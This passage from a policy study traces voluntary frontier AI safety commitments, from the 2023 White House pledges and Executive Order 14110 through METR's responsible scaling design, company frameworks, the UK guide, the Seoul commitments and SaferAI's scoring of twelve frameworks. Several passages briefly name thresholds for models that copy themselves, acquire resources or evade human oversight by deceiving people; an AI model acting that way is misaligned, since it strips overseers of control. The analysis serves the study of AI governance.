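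These scores measure disclosure, so a company may have scored zero for work it did but did not disclose. Companies have the most reason to withhold details of how they protect model weights, since publishing them could help someone steal the weights. They have much less reason to keep bug bounties secret, since these only work if outsiders know about them. Apart from commitment 6 and the clause on red-teaming procedures, the companies had not promised to publish evidence. Yes-or-no scoring also gives the same point to a token effort and a serious one. Meta, for example, got its point for protecting children through its work with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Nobody scored the companies before July 2023, so the study cannot show how much the commitments changed. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state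 what counts as fulfilment and require companies to report their progress, partly so that outsiders can see what difference a pledge has made.

### Executive Order 14110 and the 10^26 threshold

Part of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, turned pledges into legal duties. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to direct the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing powerful models with potential military or other dangerous uses. The companies had to tell the government about their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of their red-teaming. These subjects largely match those of commitments 1 and 3, but the reports were compulsory and went to officials instead of the public.

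A reporting duty needs a clearer boundary than "more powerful than the current industry frontier", because a company has to know before training whether it must report. The order directed the Commerce Department to write a technical definition. Until the department did so, the duty would apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The order does not explain the choice of 10^26, but the resulting scope resembled that of the July pledges. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the best-known model of the day, at around 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, so the duty would apply only to its successors.

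President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had put a final definition in place. This ended the federal reporting duty, but California legislators continued to use the order's 10^26 threshold. It had appeared in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 while the order was still in force, and SB 53 used it again after the revocation. The threshold was practical to reuse because companies had already had to count against it. Wang and colleagues note that the revocation did not undo the pledges.

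### Verdict on the five elements

The White House did not ask for a framework, so none of the four verdicts on duty fits. It neither shaped nor ratified a framework, and it did not leave the matter open, because that would have meant requiring companies to decide.

Companies chose whether to be covered by the pledges, and xAI, which agreed to the Seoul commitments a year later, is not among the sixteen that signed. The pledges did set a common definition of the models in scope, which applied to every company that signed. In the executive order, the government set the coverage itself, using a numerical threshold that no company had used to decide which of its models needed government attention.

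The White House chose the topics. OpenAI had already covered the five risk areas in its GPT-4 report, but other signatories had not, and by the end of 2024 most still had no public evidence of testing for all of them. This conclusion is less certain than the others because it is based on the order of events and the close similarity of the topics. The officials and OpenAI may both have taken the list from outside researchers.

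The commitments left their substance almost entirely open. Companies agreed to run tests but didn't agree on what results would be unacceptable, and they chose their own safeguards. The main exception was a set of three measures for protecting model weights, which the companies may already have had in place.

The White House selected one practice, publishing reports on new models, that OpenAI had followed and others had not. It added no penalty and assigned no one to check compliance. Zients promised to use "every lever that we have in the federal government" to enforce the commitments, but officials did not outline how. The executive order introduced a requirement to report to the government, which lasted less than fifteen months.

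## The first company policies, the UK request and the Seoul commitments

Under the White House commitments, companies promised to test their models, but not to do anything in particular if a test went badly. The idea of deciding in advance how to respond came largely from ARC Evals, a team that tested models for dangerous abilities at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. In December 2023 the team became an independent organisation and renamed itself METR.

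### The evaluators' design

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a web page from 26 September, explains the design. A developer states how capable a model it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would stop deploying or developing models until the protections improve. METR wanted each policy to have five components:

- Limits: which test results would show that it is unsafe to continue?
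- Protections: which safeguards does the company need to contain catastrophic risks?
- Evaluation: how will it catch early warning signs?
- Response: will it pause if a model goes past the limits and it cannot improve its protections quickly?
- Accountability: how can outsiders check that the company follows the policy and does not rewrite it in haste?

One of METR's examples is a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. It leads to much the same two rules as Pelican's framework. The developer does not deploy the model, even inside the company, if users could still get this help, and it develops no more such models until it can protect the weights from theft.

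METR hoped the design would suit people who disagreed about the danger. Those who feared a catastrophe would see work halt if dangerous abilities appeared, and those who thought the fear premature would lose little if none appeared. The design depended on accurate tests, and METR acknowledged that the science of testing was very new. It also saw that cautious companies might slow down while reckless ones rushed ahead, so it suggested an escape clause. A company could carry on if it thought its rivals' work unacceptably dangerous and had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation, but it would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

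METR designed these policies for companies rather than policymakers, and did not want them to replace regulation. It expected that regulators could learn from them, but did not think laws should simply copy them, since outsiders would probably want higher standards than developers had imposed on themselves.

Governments were already interested. METR wrote that it had been consulting several parties about the idea, and in a footnote to that remark it cited a press release from a California state senator, a speech by Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, and a blog post by Anthropic. This small group of researchers was therefore probably in contact with Anthropic and with politicians in the US and the UK.

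### Three companies and their thresholds

Anthropic (2023) published the first such policy on 19 September, a week before METR's page. In March, four months before the White House commitments, it had announced that it planned to develop models beyond a certain capability threshold only "if safety standards can be met", according to the forum post *Has Anthropic already made the externally legible*. In its September announcement, Anthropic (2023) credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. In the policy itself, it also acknowledged the influence of emerging government proposals in the UK, the EU and the US.

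Anthropic based its scheme loosely on the biosafety levels that the US government uses for laboratories handling dangerous germs. A chess program would be at AI Safety Level 1, and Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of a deliberate catastrophe beyond that already posed by search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

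Each level had safeguards for possessing a model and others for deploying it. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to make its security strong enough that terrorists and criminal hackers would be unlikely to steal the weights. Before deploying the model, it had to have leading experts test each kind of misuse for at least dozens of hours without getting significant help. Anthropic promised to pause if the safeguards were not ready.

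A company could accidentally train past a threshold between tests. Anthropic therefore planned to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as if they were extra computation. It also tried to make the tests trigger when a model would still need about six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. Suppose the danger starts at 600 units, so that the test triggers at 100. A model that passes at 90 units is next tested at 360, where it fails, well short of 600. Anthropic made the safety margin larger than the testing interval so that training could continue safely during testing.

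The policy also let Anthropic decide, after a test triggered, that the test had been too cautious. The company could then write new tests and resume training, after updating the policy with its board's approval. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state heading recklessly towards a global catastrophe, it could also loosen the restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments.

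OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December and refers to METR's page. It grades models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion, and model autonomy. In the weapons area, a model is "high" if it gives someone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, enough help to create a threat. Pelican's lower threshold is much the same. OpenAI scores each model with and without safeguards. It promised to deploy only models that scored medium or below with safeguards, and to stop developing any model that still scored critical with them. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and expected to refine them.

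Google DeepMind (2024) published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. It sets "critical capability levels" in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. According to the critical forum post *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a model reaches the first autonomy level if it can acquire resources on its own and use them to run extra copies of itself on rented hardware. DeepMind planned to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute, with a safety buffer of at least sixfold. At that minimum, a model that narrowly passed one test could be almost at the dangerous level by the next, which is a much smaller margin than in Anthropic's scheme.

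These were the only detailed policies that existed when governments and companies met in Seoul four days later. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both since rewritten theirs.

### The British request

In September 2023 Donelan asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit, which the UK would host at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. On 27 October the government published the companies' answers and a long guide, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Its press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The government page that collects the answers also includes one from Inflection. These seven companies were the ones that had signed the White House commitments in July.

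The government had asked about nine areas. It drew six of them from the July pledges, combining the promises on sharing information and on public reporting and dropping the promise to use AI against problems such as cancer. It added two more, on monitoring misuse and on auditing training data, because it thought the pledges were not enough. The remaining area, responsible capability scaling, came first on the list. The government wrote that the order did not reflect importance, but it treated this area as a framework for managing all the others.

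Under this heading, the government described an arrangement very similar to METR's, in which a company ties safeguards to thresholds and prepares to pause if the safeguards are not in place. The company also tells the authorities what it is doing and lets outsiders verify that it follows its own policy.

The press release described this as a new framework that "several" companies were already putting into action. At the time, only Anthropic had published a detailed policy of this kind. OpenAI published its policy seven weeks later and Google DeepMind nearly seven months later, although both may have been working on theirs in October.

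The government deliberately kept the guide voluntary. It called the guide a "potential menu", wrote that it was not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies", and left companies to judge which parts applied to them. Donelan told a committee of MPs that autumn, according to a UK Parliament transcript, that the government planned no AI bill in that session. A company that ignored the request would have faced only some embarrassment.

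### The guide compared with Anthropic's policy

The overlap between the two texts is unsurprising, since the government said it had collected the guide's practices from companies, academics and civil society. Where the guide differs from Anthropic's policy, it tends to call for more outside control.

In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, assessed how far Anthropic followed this part of the guide. From its 27 detailed practices, they selected those they thought essential to preventing a catastrophe and judged Anthropic against them. They also cited an earlier review by a Cambridge centre that found Anthropic the best of the companies on responsible capability scaling.

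Anthropic did well on pausing, because it promised to pause and to manage its finances so that it could afford to, whereas the guide only recommends that companies "make preparations" to pause. Anderson-Samways and colleagues also praised it for requiring safeguards that make expert attacks on the model fail, rather than only requiring that experts attempt them.

Its thresholds were weaker. The UK government wanted thresholds specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one. Pelican's rule meets this standard, because anyone who learns that nine volunteers succeeded with the model and four without it can divide nine by four. Two experts could easily disagree about whether a risk has "substantially" increased. Anthropic's autonomy threshold, with its 50% success rate, is much closer to what the government wanted.

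Anderson-Samways and colleagues suggested borrowing risk tolerances from other dangerous industries. Regulators elsewhere have set the highest tolerable frequency of an accident that kills a thousand or more people at between once in 10,000 years and once in 10 billion years. Anthropic provisionally described level 4 as a model that had become the main source of national security risk in an area such as biological weapons. Anderson-Samways and colleagues took this to mean that AI would add at least as much risk as already existed. One estimate puts the existing risk of a biological attack on that scale above 1% a year, more than a hundred times the most lenient tolerance.

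The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because level 4 was meant to trigger stronger safeguards, and a model just below it would still have level 3 safeguards. But it shows how much difference a word like "main" can make. Anderson-Samways and colleagues thought that a government agency or an industry body should eventually standardise the thresholds for everyone.

Anthropic's policy differed most from the British guide on the role of governments. Under the guide, a company informs the authorities when a model reaches a threshold, and again before deployment, once the safeguards are in place. Anthropic's policy mentioned consulting governments only before loosening the rules in an emergency. Anthropic also promised to work with law enforcement on the most serious misuse, but that commitment concerned dangerous customers rather than dangerous models. It had also put off most outside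 verification until level 4, while Anderson-Samways and colleagues wanted it from level 3.

### The Seoul commitments, outcome by outcome

On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had already made the White House pledges. The other seven were xAI, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. More companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. The UK government's page for the commitments dates these additions to 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit.

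The central promise, which comes before the numbered paragraphs, is that each company would publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France. A company could change its approach later if it explained the changes publicly. The companies also affirmed eight "current best practices", which are the eight White House commitments, shortened but in the same order.

**Outcome 1** (paragraphs I to V in AGORA's copy of the text) is that companies identify, assess and manage risks. Companies assess risk throughout a model's life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless they adequately reduce it. They must explain how they chose the thresholds, give examples, and make it possible to tell whether a model has crossed one.

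The text does not specify who deems a risk intolerable. The law firm Freshfields took this to be the company, which fits the rest of the paragraph. Tech Monitor's *AI safety commitments* reported that the signatories had agreed no common, precise definition of the thresholds. Under the commitments, companies should set thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". The thresholds should also fit any relevant international agreements that those governments have joined.

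Paragraph IV contains the document's strongest promise, which is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if a company cannot keep the risk below its own thresholds. If Pelican had signed and had made the hundred-hour test part of its threshold, the promise would have barred it from releasing its model after the filters failed that test. But Pelican could also have raised the threshold beforehand and published its reasons.

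**Outcome 2**, a single paragraph, covers accountability inside the company. Companies commit to keeping the promises in Outcome 1 and to assigning people, responsibilities and sufficient resources to the work.

**Outcome 3** is transparency. Companies will be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial information whose sensitivity outweighs the benefit to society. They should still share withheld details with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". They will also explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing their models and their compliance, so a company could meet this commitment by stating that no outsiders take part.

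Governments therefore serve as advisers whom a company may consult. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. The UK had done more than any other government to bring about the commitments, but it was not the home government of any of the original sixteen companies, nine of which were American.

### Who wrote the Seoul text

No drafts seem to be public, and the two governments announced the result without describing the bargaining. The wording offers some clues, however.

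In its October guide, the UK government defined frontier AI as very capable general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The Seoul definition is the same apart from a few words. Paragraphs I to IV of the Seoul text also follow the order of the British guide, from risk assessment to thresholds, safeguards and what happens when the safeguards are inadequate. The long shared definition and the matching order are fairly good evidence that whoever drafted the Seoul text, probably British officials, worked from the British guide. The table compares both with Anthropic's policy.

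| Point | Anthropic, September 2023 | UK guide, October 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Dangerous capabilities that define each safety level | Specific enough for different observers to agree | Chosen by the company; a breach must be possible to assess |
| Advice on thresholds | Biosecurity experts and ARC Evals | Outside stakeholders, including governments | Trusted actors, including home governments "as appropriate" |
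| Safeguards not ready | Pause training or delay deployment | Prepare to pause training or reduce access | Do not develop or deploy |
| Telling governments | Only when loosening the policy in an emergency | At each threshold and again before deployment | Details not made public, "as appropriate" |
| Outside checks | Mostly from level 4 | External verification, such as independent audits | Explain outsiders' role, "if at all" |

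Between the October guide and the May commitments, the provisions that gave outsiders some control became weaker, and the promise to stop became firmer. Companies had an obvious reason to want weaker provisions, since they had to sign the commitments and would not have wanted to notify officials before every major release. But the guide was only a list of suggestions, so its drafters were free to include demanding ones. Officials who wanted signatures from companies in six countries, including China, may have weakened the provisions before any company saw them.

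Google DeepMind's timing suggests that companies were also preparing for the summit. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company would discuss its framework in Seoul the following week. One commentator, in the forum post *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, hoped that the company had rushed the document out for the summit and would soon publish something stronger. If this guess about motive is right, the prospect of the Seoul commitments helped produce one of the three policies that seem to have come before them.

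### The countries' own thresholds

On the second day of the summit, 27 countries and the European Union signed a separate text, the Seoul Ministerial Statement. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they agreed to develop shared thresholds for when a frontier AI model's capabilities could pose "severe risks" without suitable safeguards. They would work with companies, civil society and academics, and aimed to have proposals ready for discussion before the French summit. China took part in the talks but is not listed as a signatory.

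Donelan said companies would establish the thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". In principle the countries had the more basic task, because if they had agreed on what counts as severe, they could have asked why a particular company's threshold for an intolerable risk was higher.

The ministers began with two examples. One was a model that meaningfully helps non-state groups develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. The other was a model that can evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself. Neither example included a number or a test, and Anthropic and OpenAI had already published more detailed versions of both.

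Governments had kept the task of setting shared thresholds for themselves, but they seem to have produced nothing more precise than the pledge. The declaration from the Paris summit in February 2025 contained no shared thresholds, and neither the United Kingdom nor the United States signed it. The closest thing to an official definition of severity came from one American state, California, which defined a "catastrophic risk" in SB 53 by numbers of casualties and dollars of damage. Meanwhile, the companies published their own thresholds.

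### Verdict on the five elements

The UK request and the Seoul commitments need separate verdicts, because only at Seoul did companies promise to have a framework.

The UK government asked each company about responsible capability scaling, but a company could answer without adopting any thresholds. Unless the government also approached companies that did not reply, it asked only an existing group, the seven July signatories.

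The UK government selected the nine areas, but companies had already accepted six of them in July, and Anthropic had adopted the most important of the rest. LBC's *ChatGPT maker among AI firms to publish safety policies in transparency push* (2023) nonetheless described them as the government's own proposal. The government's contribution was to present Anthropic's practice to six other companies as something they should take a position on. METR had influenced Anthropic and very likely Donelan, so the choice of areas may owe as much to METR as to either of them.

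The UK government let companies decide what their policies would contain, although its guide was the most demanding description of a good framework then available from any public authority. It asked companies to publish their policies, as Anthropic had already chosen to do, but added no checks or penalties.

At Seoul, the governments chose which duty the companies would take on. METR found in August 2024 that three of the sixteen signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had detailed policies before the summit. Those three had little to change, while the other thirteen still had a framework to write. This is the clearest case so far of an authority making a few companies' practice general, although each company was free to refuse.

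The companies partly decided coverage by choosing whether to sign, but the definition of the models in scope almost certainly came from the UK. The governments chose the main parts of a framework, and Anthropic and OpenAI already had those parts in some form. The governments did not specify which dangers a framework should address. The ministers named weapons and the evasion of human oversight in their own statement, but the companies' text refers only to "severe risks", which is less specific than the five areas in the White House commitments.

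The Seoul commitments also left the level of every threshold open. They did specify the consequence of crossing one without adequate safeguards, but this was again selected from existing company policies, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to stop in that situation.

The governments chose publication as the requirement and set the deadline, but they gave no one the job of checking compliance. In 2025 the campaign group PauseAI UK accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without the transparency that paragraph VIII requires. MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025) reported that sixty British lawmakers signed the complaint. The commitments provide nobody else to complain to, so PauseAI's letter, *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), is addressed to the company's own chief executive.

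## The frameworks companies published around the Paris summit

At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Four more joined them three days before it opened. The table shows which companies had published a framework by December 2025, based on METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Signatory | Document | First published |
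|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | 2024 |
| Magic (joined February 2025) | AGI Readiness Policy | 2024 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | February 2025 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 |
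| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Draft February 2025, final version August 2025 |
| Nvidia (joined February 2025) | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | After the summit, by December 2025 |
| IBM | Only a summary of its existing AI governance | No framework |
| Samsung | Only a framework for AI that runs on its devices | No framework for severe risks |
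| Inflection, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | None | No framework |
| MiniMax, 01.AI (joined February 2025) | None | No framework |

Ten of the original sixteen therefore met the deadline, if xAI's draft counts. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories failed to keep their commitments, while Stelling and colleagues list six. The shorter list omits IBM and Samsung, which published something, though not what they had promised.

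Neither Mistral, the only French signatory, nor any of the three Chinese signatories published a framework. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) reports that seventeen Chinese developers had made separate voluntary commitments, including one to define "realistic safety risk baselines". Those commitments resemble the Seoul ones in substance, so the gap in the Chinese record is partly a lack of published documents.

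### Five frameworks compared

Four of the five frameworks below are from American or British developers, and the fifth is from G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates. Most of the details come from METR's comparison and the study by Stelling and colleagues.

| Framework | Risk areas | What stops work | Outsiders' role |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Development halts at "critical" capability until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Security auditors; testers of safeguards if OpenAI thinks them necessary |
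| Anthropic, May 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, automated AI research, cyberattacks | Training of equally or more capable models pauses until the required security is in place | Expert advice; a roughly yearly review of whether Anthropic followed its procedures |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | The same weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, misalignment | Google DeepMind judges that the risk is not acceptable | Optional advice; it "aims" to tell governments about serious public dangers |
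| Meta, February 2025 | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Development stops if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta cannot mitigate it | Experts help to imagine threats "where relevant" |
| G42, February 2025 | Biological threats, cyberattacks | Development pauses if security is inadequate; G42 restricts deployment if other safeguards are | A yearly external audit; expert advice "as deemed appropriate" |

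OpenAI's 2023 framework graded models on persuasion, but its 2025 version does not. Google DeepMind did the opposite in this risk area, adding manipulation to its 2025 version after leaving it out in 2024. OpenAI and Meta have published their criteria for including a risk, such as that it must be plausible and measurable, but Stelling and colleagues found that neither company explains why the excluded risks fail those criteria. Cohere, a Canadian company, does explain why it left out nuclear weapons and self-replicating models, saying that the research on them is still immature.

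Each company sets its own thresholds, and the companies differ mainly in who inside the company has to agree. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group approves the descriptions of each threat, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on release. Anthropic's board approves changes to the whole policy after the company consults its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. At the South Korean company Naver, the board or its risk committee makes the final decision.

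At Seoul, the companies had agreed to take outside advice on thresholds, but their frameworks show little sign of it. Stelling and colleagues scored companies on whether they had any process for seeking outside guidance on how much risk to accept, and almost every company got zero. Google DeepMind got 10% for mentioning research and information from industry forums. Companies could have consulted officials privately, and they had agreed at Seoul to do so only "as appropriate".

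xAI is unusual in publishing numerical thresholds, but a numerical threshold is not necessarily strict. According to METR, xAI will deploy a model only if it answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test and its rate of dishonesty on a test called MASK is below one in two. A model that was dishonest 49% of the time would therefore meet the MASK threshold. xAI's draft framework had also contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and in August it published a final version without the capability thresholds, though the timing doesn't establish why it removed them.

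### What happens when a rival goes first

OpenAI's April 2025 revision says the company may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI will first confirm that the risk has really changed, and it will announce the adjustment publicly. Anthropic has a similar clause, under which it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival reaches a dangerous capability without equivalent protections, reasoning that its own addition to the risk would be small.

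Two other companies' definitions have a similar effect. Google DeepMind can treat the security of a model's weights as adequate if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. Meta's threshold depends on whether a model "uniquely" enables a disaster, so a model that offers the same help as one already on the market may not meet it.

The argument for this is reasonable. Suppose Heron has released a model as capable as Pelican's, with filters that fail after ten hours of attack. A terrorist would use Heron's model, so holding Pelican to its hundred-hour test would prevent very little harm and send customers to the less careful company.

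But Pelican might then release a model whose filters last twenty hours, and Gannet could use both releases as its baseline. Each company could honestly claim to have added little while total risk kept rising. Stelling and colleagues warn of this kind of collective weakening. The argument is also weaker if Heron's lapse is temporary, because Heron may fix its filters next month while Pelican's looser model stays in use.

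METR's 2023 design had also allowed for reckless rivals, but only as a last resort. The Seoul commitments do not rule out the newer clauses about rivals, because the companies promised to stay below thresholds they set themselves. A company that defines its threshold by what rivals do can loosen it without breaking that promise.

### Scoring the frameworks

METR's comparison records whether a framework has a given element. Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI tried to measure how much each company had committed to. They scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria and published each of the 780 scores with the supporting quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

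The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which an earlier paper by some of the same people had adapted to AI. They fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. A company scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 25% on one it addresses partly, 50% moderately and 75% well, with extra steps at 10% and 90%. A commitment worded as "we will" scores higher than one worded as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups and another the fourth, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

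Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42 scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and Nvidia 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%.

Stelling and colleagues then calculated a "peer ceiling", the weighted score a company would get if it matched the highest score any company achieved on each criterion. Suppose two imaginary companies, Pelican and Heron, are graded on two equally weighted criteria. Pelican scores 75% on having a risk officer and 10% on testing its filters, and Heron scores 25% and 50%. Pelican averages 42.5% and Heron 37.5%, but a company that matched the better score on each criterion would average 62.5%. For the twelve real companies, the ceiling is 54%, three times the median score.

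| Group of criteria | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where good practices exist but are spread across different companies. G42 has a committee of executives for AI risk and scored 90% on that criterion, while nine of the other companies scored zero. OpenAI scored 90% for its advisory group, and Anthropic scored 90% for protecting staff who report breaches. Companies can copy arrangements like these from one another, or from banks and airlines, without any new science.

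The best scores were lowest in risk analysis, which suggests that companies would gain less there by copying one another. No company expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not give the probability it would tolerate. All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish, and none scored above 10% on having a process for finding kinds of risk not yet listed.

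### How far to trust the scores

A low score is good evidence that a framework contains few commitments outsiders could hold the company to. It is much weaker evidence that the company is careless, because the scores are based only on the frameworks. A company with strong safety practices scores badly if it publishes little about them, and a company can score well while ignoring its published promises. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which had promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's abilities and limits.

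The scores are also a poor measure of whether a commitment is any good. Pelican would still get credit for having a numerical threshold if it raised its factor from two to fifty, which would let almost any model through.

Some of the scores are debatable. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 50% for its commitment to halt development, one of the four highest scores. They called the commitment heavily hedged, since xAI says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". G42 and Microsoft got 25% or less. But in the passages METR quotes, G42 writes that development "must be paused" if it cannot reach the necessary security, and Microsoft writes that it "will pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Those promises look firmer than xAI's. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI helped G42, which came third, to write its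 framework.

Small differences in rank therefore mean little. Meta scored one point above Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, a site that rates companies on their wider safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

The true ceiling is probably a bit below 54%, because taking the best of twelve scores on every criterion favors cases where the scorers were too generous. The figure also combines practices from companies of very different sizes. Amazon scored well on security partly because it spent nearly three pages describing the infrastructure of its own cloud business, which a start-up like Magic could not simply adopt. Still, a threefold gap is too large for scoring noise to explain, and most companies could have promised considerably more by February 2025 using only what others in the industry had already written down.

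### The older standards

Engineers and managers wrote rules for handling risk long before frontier safety frameworks existed. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, compares five of the frameworks with international standards, mainly ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI. The memo is not fully independent of the scoring study, because Siméon Campos of SaferAI worked on both.

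The frameworks differ most sharply from the standards in what their thresholds measure. Under the standards, an organisation judges a risk by the severity and likelihood of harm and explains why it chose its criteria. Most frameworks instead use thresholds for what a model can do and leave the link to actual harm implicit.

Pelican's threshold, a factor of two, does not account for how many people try to make a weapon. Suppose that one in a thousand novices who try would succeed without the model, and two in a thousand with it. If ten people a year try, the model adds one successful attack every hundred years. If a thousand try, it adds one every year, which is a hundred times the risk. To follow the standards, Pelican would have to estimate the number of attempts, at least roughly, and say what level of harm it would accept.

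Ziosi and colleagues found other gaps. The standards make top management ultimately responsible and separate the people who manage risk from those who oversee them. The frameworks vary on both points, and most are vague about whether the people responsible will get enough money and staff. The standards also call for continual improvement in how well the system works, but the frameworks mostly promise updates, and an update can weaken a framework.

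The frameworks handle matters specific to AI better than the standards do. They name particular dangers in advance and set the points at which a company must test again. They also provide for outside testers to attack a model's safeguards, which the standards rarely mention. ISO 31000 is abstract because it can apply to almost any organisation, and ISO reviews its standards only every five years.

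Ziosi and colleagues want future standards to combine the two. That would improve the reasoning in a framework, but it would not by itself take the decision away from the company. Under ISO 31000, each organisation chooses its own risk criteria, so Pelican would still decide how much risk is acceptable even if a government required every developer to follow the standard.

### What governments did between Seoul and Paris

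The main official contribution was a conference that the UK AI Safety Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, held in the San Francisco Bay Area on 21 and 22 November 2024. About a hundred invited people discussed how to design frameworks. In reply to a freedom of information request, the UK government described the event as closed and primarily for signatories, though researchers also came from universities, the RAND Corporation and the AI Now Institute, among others. The government said it aimed to give companies a clearer idea of where to strengthen their safety plans.

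Six signatories published frameworks in the three months after the conference, which may well have influenced them. But the timing is weak evidence, because the companies also had a deadline to meet and could draw on METR's earlier comparison and five published policies. The UK institute later analysed what the frameworks had in common, without scoring them.

Some companies may also have been anticipating EU rules. By the end of 2024, the second draft of the EU's code of practice included a commitment to adopt a safety framework and give it to the regulator. If that prompted companies to write one early, public authorities had more influence at this step than the Seoul timetable suggests. Mistral does not fit this explanation well, since it had more reason than most companies to prepare for European rules and published no framework.

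No government seems to have publicly checked whether companies met the deadline. The UK government's page for the commitments has one logged change, the addition of the four late signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before frameworks were due. MLex (2025) reported the additions that day and got no reply from the UK technology ministry. The update did not show which companies had published a framework, though adding this would have needed no legal power and taken perhaps an afternoon.

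No government appears to have responded publicly to a missing framework. The summit's joint statement opened with sustainable development, digital divides and open models (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025).

Nonprofits did the checking instead. On 19 February The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog, published grades for the sixteen original signatories. Six received an F, and the highest grade was a B-, which went to Anthropic. Ten had not fulfilled every part of the commitment, including Meta and xAI, although both had published something. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, also referred to a civil society tracker when it later described the Seoul commitments in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

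### Verdict on the five elements

Governments had already chosen at Seoul the duty to have a framework, and they made no new decision on it. The Paris deadline tested whether companies would honour that duty without pressure, and ten of the sixteen did. The six that did not included Inflection, which had also signed the White House commitments, and IBM, which could easily have afforded the work.

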